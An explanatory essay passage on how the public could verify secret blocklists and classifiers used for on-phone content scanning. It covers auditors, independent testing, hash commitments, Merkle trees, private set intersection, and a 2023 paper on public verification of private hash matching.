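A vendor can let a few trusted people read a rule that it keeps secret from everyone else. Thomas and colleagues, who work at Google, call these people privileged auditors. They could see the whole blocklist and the original harmful material behind each entry, and judge whether the entry was justified. Thomas and colleagues avoid recommending who the auditors should be. If the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, others may reasonably doubt the result, and a confidentiality agreement could stop the auditor from naming the entries they objected to. The auditor also needs a way to confirm that the list they read is the one on people's phones.

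Independent testers can work without seeing the rule. A laboratory could run thousands of harmful and harmless examples through a finished product and publish the error rates. This suits classifiers well, because nobody can judge them by reading them. But the testers will miss a strange entry that none of their examples triggers. If the vendor learns what is in the test, it can adjust the product to do well on those examples. The results may also go out of date with the next update.

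The vendor could instead publish each rule some time after replacing it. Historians and journalists could then find patterns that a quick test would miss. But people affected by a mistake in a rule would get no help while it was in use, and a delay doesn't protect a list that hardly changes, such as a list of slurs. Readers would also have to trust that the vendor had released the real list rather than a cleaned-up version.

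If a vendor publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each list when it ships, as Apple planned to do for its photo matching, anyone can later check that the list the vendor releases is the one it shipped. Even before that release, the hash makes it hard for the vendor to secretly give a different list to people in one country or to one dissident, though everyone could still have the same bad list.

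Thomas and colleagues use a more flexible kind of fingerprint, called a Merkle tree. The vendor hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root, which it publishes. To prove that an entry belongs to the list, the vendor supplies that entry's hash and the other hashes needed to recalculate the root. For a list of a million entries, about twenty are enough, and they reveal nothing readable about the rest of the list.

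The researchers combine this with private set intersection. Unlike Apple's abandoned design, theirs gives the phone the result, so the phone can block the item or warn the user. If the phone blocks something by mistake, its owner gets evidence they can show to anyone they trust, such as a journalist or a judge. That person can verify, without special access, that the entry came from the vendor's list. The researchers also want auditors to be able to reconstruct every entry the list has ever contained, including those the vendor has removed.

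The design still depends on somebody noticing the mistake. It can't stop the people who supply entries from adding harmless material, only make them more likely to get caught. It also doesn't try to stop people from tampering with their phones to avoid the check, and scammers can still pose as ordinary users to find out whether the list includes their own pages. Because the check needs a server and covers only known items, it couldn't replace a classifier that judges new photos offline.

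*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) develops three kinds of proof, designed for systems like Apple's, that could make a hidden list of image hashes easier to trust.

One proof lets users check that outside groups, such as child-safety organizations, have approved the exact list on their phones. Users would still have to trust those groups to have examined the list properly and resisted pressure from governments.

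Another proof shows that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. A human rights group could ask for proof that the list didn't include a famous photograph of a protest. This protects only the pictures that somebody thinks to ask about. It also works better for pictures than for words. If a vendor agreed to prove which words weren't on a list of slurs, someone could ask about every word in the dictionary and work out the list from the vendor's refusals.

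The third ensures that users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures. Otherwise, they might never learn that a company had looked at their private photos by mistake. The notice gives them a reason to complain, but it comes too late to prevent the intrusion.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their methods as practical and efficient, but they say technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. For example, a proof can show that a picture isn't on the list, but not that the list's owner has sensible ideas about what belongs there.

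None of these proofs can show that a nudity classifier makes few mistakes, because the classifier has no list of entries to check. A vendor could instead combine two of the simpler methods. An independent laboratory could test the classifier and publish its error rates with a hash of the version it tested, and phone owners or researchers could check whether their phones had the same version. Each update would change the classifier's hash, so the laboratory would have to test every new version before anyone could rely on the error rates again.
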